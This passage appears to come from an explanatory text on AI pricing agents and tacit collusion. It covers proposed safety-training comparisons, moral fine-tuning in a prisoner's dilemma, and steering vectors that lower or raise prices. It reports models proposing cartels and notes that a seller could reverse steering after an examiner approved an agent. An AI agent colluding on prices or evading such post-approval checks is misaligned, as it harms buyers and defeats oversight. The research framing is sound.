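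Comparing two versions of the same model would isolate the effect of safety training. Both would get the same training in following instructions and solving problems, but only one would also get safety training. A raw pre-trained model would be a poor control because it might fail to follow the pricing instructions at all. Developers already make "helpful-only" versions of their models, with little or no training to refuse, to test for dangerous capabilities. These would be suitable controls.

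We would then test each version in two kinds of market, one with a message channel and one without. The table shows the results we would expect, depending on what safety training changes.

| What safety training changes | With messages | With prices only |
|---|---|---|
| Only language | Milder wording, but as many agreements and the same prices | Milder reasoning, same prices |
| Agreements | Fewer agreements, and lower prices if the agreements had raised them | Same prices |
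| Pricing itself | Lower prices | Lower prices |

Researchers should test both versions of the model on antitrust law, since safety training might add legal knowledge as well as a tendency to refuse. They should also have both versions set prices as a monopolist, to check whether the safer one charges less because it has become worse at pricing. A third version, given the same amount of unrelated training, would show whether extra training of any kind changes prices.

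The number of runs would be manageable. If prices varied between runs as much as they did for Riemer and colleagues' model under its default prompt, about 35 runs per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a price drop of 0.10, roughly half of that model's markup. Detecting a drop of 0.05 with the same probability would take about 140 runs per version.

No published study appears to have made this comparison. One obstacle is that outsiders rarely have access to helpful-only versions of the leading models. Many open models are available in both a raw and a finished version, but the two differ in all of their later training, not only the safety part.

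There is somewhat more evidence about agreements, but it has the same flaw. Newer OpenAI models declined Zeng and Rudzicz's openly unfair secret channel far more often than GPT-4.1 did, as we would expect if refusal training had improved. But Claude Fable 5 proposed more cartels than the older Opus 4.8. In both comparisons the newer models were also more capable, so neither result measures the effect of safety training. Safety training may well reduce agreements, given how it works, but nobody has shown that it lowers the price buyers pay.

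### Training a preference

Developers could instead train a model on how to make decisions in a market. Lu and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, using worked examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. They wrote 400 examples for each of two characters. The self-interested character maximises its own expected payoff. The moral character gives equal weight to that payoff and the payoff it would get if the other player acted the same way.

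In one set of payoffs, mutual cooperation pays each player 81 and mutual defection pays each 38. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 90 and leaves the cooperator with 34. The examples assume that 28% of people cooperate in response to cooperation and 11% in response to defection. Cooperating first is then worth $0.28\times81+0.72\times34=47.16$, and defecting first is worth $0.11\times90+0.89\times38=43.72$. The self-interested character therefore cooperates when it moves first but always defects when it moves second. The moral character also returns cooperation when it moves second, because two players who both did so would get 81 each.

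Lu and colleagues then put pairs of these agents in the two-seller market solved earlier and gave them Fish and colleagues' profit and sales prompts. They planned three runs of 300 rounds for each pairing and averaged the prices over the last 20 rounds.

| Seller and rival | Price, profit prompt | Price, sales prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-4o against itself | 1.838 | 1.528 |
| Self-interested against itself | 1.726 | 1.475 |
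| Moral against itself | 1.639 | 1.436 |
| Moral against self-interested | 1.683 | 1.490 |
| Self-interested against moral | 1.656 | 1.483 |

With the profit prompt, moral training removed a little over half of GPT-4o's markup. If the two moral sellers had both kept their price at 1.639, buyers' surplus would have been about 56, compared with 39 at GPT-4o's price and 71.5 at the competitive price. Switching from the profit prompt to the sales prompt lowered unmodified GPT-4o's price by 0.31, more than moral training did with either prompt (0.20 with the profit prompt and 0.09 with the sales prompt). With so few runs, the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

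It is also unclear what the moral agent learned. Lu and colleagues say that its price of 1.436, slightly below the competitive level, is consistent with a preference for behaviour that everyone could adopt. But their own formula points the other way. Applied to prices, it becomes

$$U_i=(1-\kappa)\,\pi(p_i,p_j)+\kappa\,\pi(p_i,p_i)$$

where $\pi(p_i,p_j)$ is seller $i$'s profit when its rival charges $p_j$, and $\kappa$ is the moral weight, here 0.5. The second term is the profit if both sellers charge the same price, which is highest at the *monopoly* price. In a single round, two sellers that followed this formula would each set a margin of $\mu/(1-1.5s)$, where $s$ is each seller's share of buyers. The result is a price of about 1.71, or 16% above the competitive level. The moral character's rule considers what would happen if every *seller* acted the same way, and it gives no weight to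 buyers.

The moral agent must therefore have charged less for some other reason. Cooperativeness doesn't explain it either. In the prisoner's dilemma, unmodified GPT-4o responded to cooperation by cooperating 98% of the time, the moral agent did so 89% of the time and the self-interested agent never did, but the self-interested agent's prices fell between those of the other two. The fine-tuned agents didn't fully act in character even in the game they had trained on. The self-interested agent always cooperated when it moved first, although defecting would have been more profitable given its stated beliefs about the other player.

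This experiment still shows that changing a model's parameters can lower prices when the prompt stays the same. But it didn't test the kind of safety training that developers normally use, and the resulting price differed from the one its rule would have predicted. A developer that trained a model this way would have to measure its prices in many markets, because the model may not apply the intended rule when it sets them.

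### Steering towards the competitive price

Riemer and colleagues went further in targeting conduct by choosing examples according to what happened after each decision. They took ten 300-round runs of their 7-billion-parameter model and, from every round, simulated ten possible continuations of ten rounds each to see whether profits would rise or fall. They then picked the 50 decisions followed by the largest shifts towards collusion and the 50 followed by the largest shifts towards competition.

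For each of these decisions, they recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reasons. The average difference between the two groups gives a direction, called a steering vector:

$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{high}}_n-h^{\text{low}}_n\right), \qquad h'=h+m\,v$$

Here $h^{\text{high}}_n$ and $h^{\text{low}}_n$ are the activations for the $n$-th collusive and the $n$-th competitive decision. While the model writes its answer, the researchers add $m$ times the vector (rescaled to length 1) to its activations $h$ at one layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. A negative $m$ pushes the model towards competition. Adding the vector leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it isn't training in the strict sense.

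With $m=-50$ and the ordinary profit prompt, the average price fell from 1.669 to 1.494, only 1.4% above the competitive level, and Δ fell from 0.442 to 0.013. The weaker setting, $m=-15$, also lowered the average price, to 1.529. These agents started near the competitive price, as did the GPT-5.4 agents told to avoid collusion, so the result shows that steering can keep prices low but doesn't show that it can lower prices that are already high.

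The method also worked with three sellers, and when the researchers steered only one of two sellers or two of three, but steering one of three had no statistically significant effect. In another test, the researchers raised the unit cost from 1 to 3.2 and then to 10. At a cost of 10, stronger steering still changed profits reliably but no longer had a significant effect on prices. They list a competitive price of 10.49 for that market, but multiplying all the money amounts by ten would give 14.73, so either the market differed in more than its units or the benchmark is wrong.

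Riemer and colleagues also used the same 100 decisions to build steering vectors for five Qwen3 models.

| Model, steered with $m=-50$ | Average price | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.494 | 0.013 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.575 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.480 | −0.007 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.508 | 0.062 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.569 | −0.001 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.486 | 0.025 |

The method reportedly generalises almost flawlessly to large models and loses some performance only when a model is too small to price well. The 14-billion-parameter model is an exception. Its Δ is almost exactly 0, but buyers paid about 7% more than the competitive price. If both sellers had held steady at that higher price, 1.569, their Δ would have been about 0.33, so they must have lost profit through uneven or erratic pricing. The 4- and 32-billion-parameter models priced within 1% of the competitive level.

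Steering can also be reversed. With $m=+50$, the original model charged 1.766 and reached a Δ of 0.781, higher than with an explicit instruction to collude. A seller that controls its own copy of a model could remove the steering or change its sign after an examiner had approved the agent. Riemer and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but they suggest that either might last longer, though it would cost more and could affect unrelated abilities.

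### What restraint costs a seller

Restraint reduces sellers' profits when it works. The two steered sellers earned about 18% less than the unsteered pair. If prices held steady at the averages in the earlier table, two moral sellers with the profit prompt would earn about 14% less than two copies of unmodified GPT-4o. Most of that loss is the extra profit that competition is supposed to remove, so it doesn't mean the agents became worse at their job. But Riemer and colleagues warn that steering at a badly chosen strength can make a model less competent and less coherent.

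Prices can also end up too low. Garra argues that regulators should not necessarily aim for a price below the competitive level, because it may reflect excessive competitive pressure. At the moral agents' price of 1.436, each seller would earn about 7% less than at the competitive price, and buyers would gain slightly more than the two sellers lost. The shortfall is much more serious at 1.044, the price Keppo and colleagues' agents charged when told to avoid tacit collusion.

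If only one seller restrains itself, it need not earn much less than its rival. By charging 1.494 while its rival charges 1.669, it would undercut the rival and earn 30.3 against the rival's 20.4. The rival's most profitable reply is a price of about 1.48, after which both would earn about 23. That is less than the 29.5 the restrained seller could have earned if both had stayed at 1.669.

The moral seller in Lu and colleagues' mixed pair had a different disadvantage, which was that it was too rigid. With the profit prompt, it settled on a price and rarely changed it, so the self-interested seller could charge slightly less and earn more. At their average prices, the difference in earnings would be about 7%.

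Riemer and colleagues warn that firms that refrain from using powerful agents may be at a competitive disadvantage. The disadvantage could be small for a firm whose agent is trained to charge the competitive price, because no seller can gain by being the only one to move away from that price. If a developer trained all its pricing agents this way, a seller that switched to another developer's agent would gain little unless its rival also started charging more. But both sellers would earn more if both switched, and the training would not prevent them from switching.
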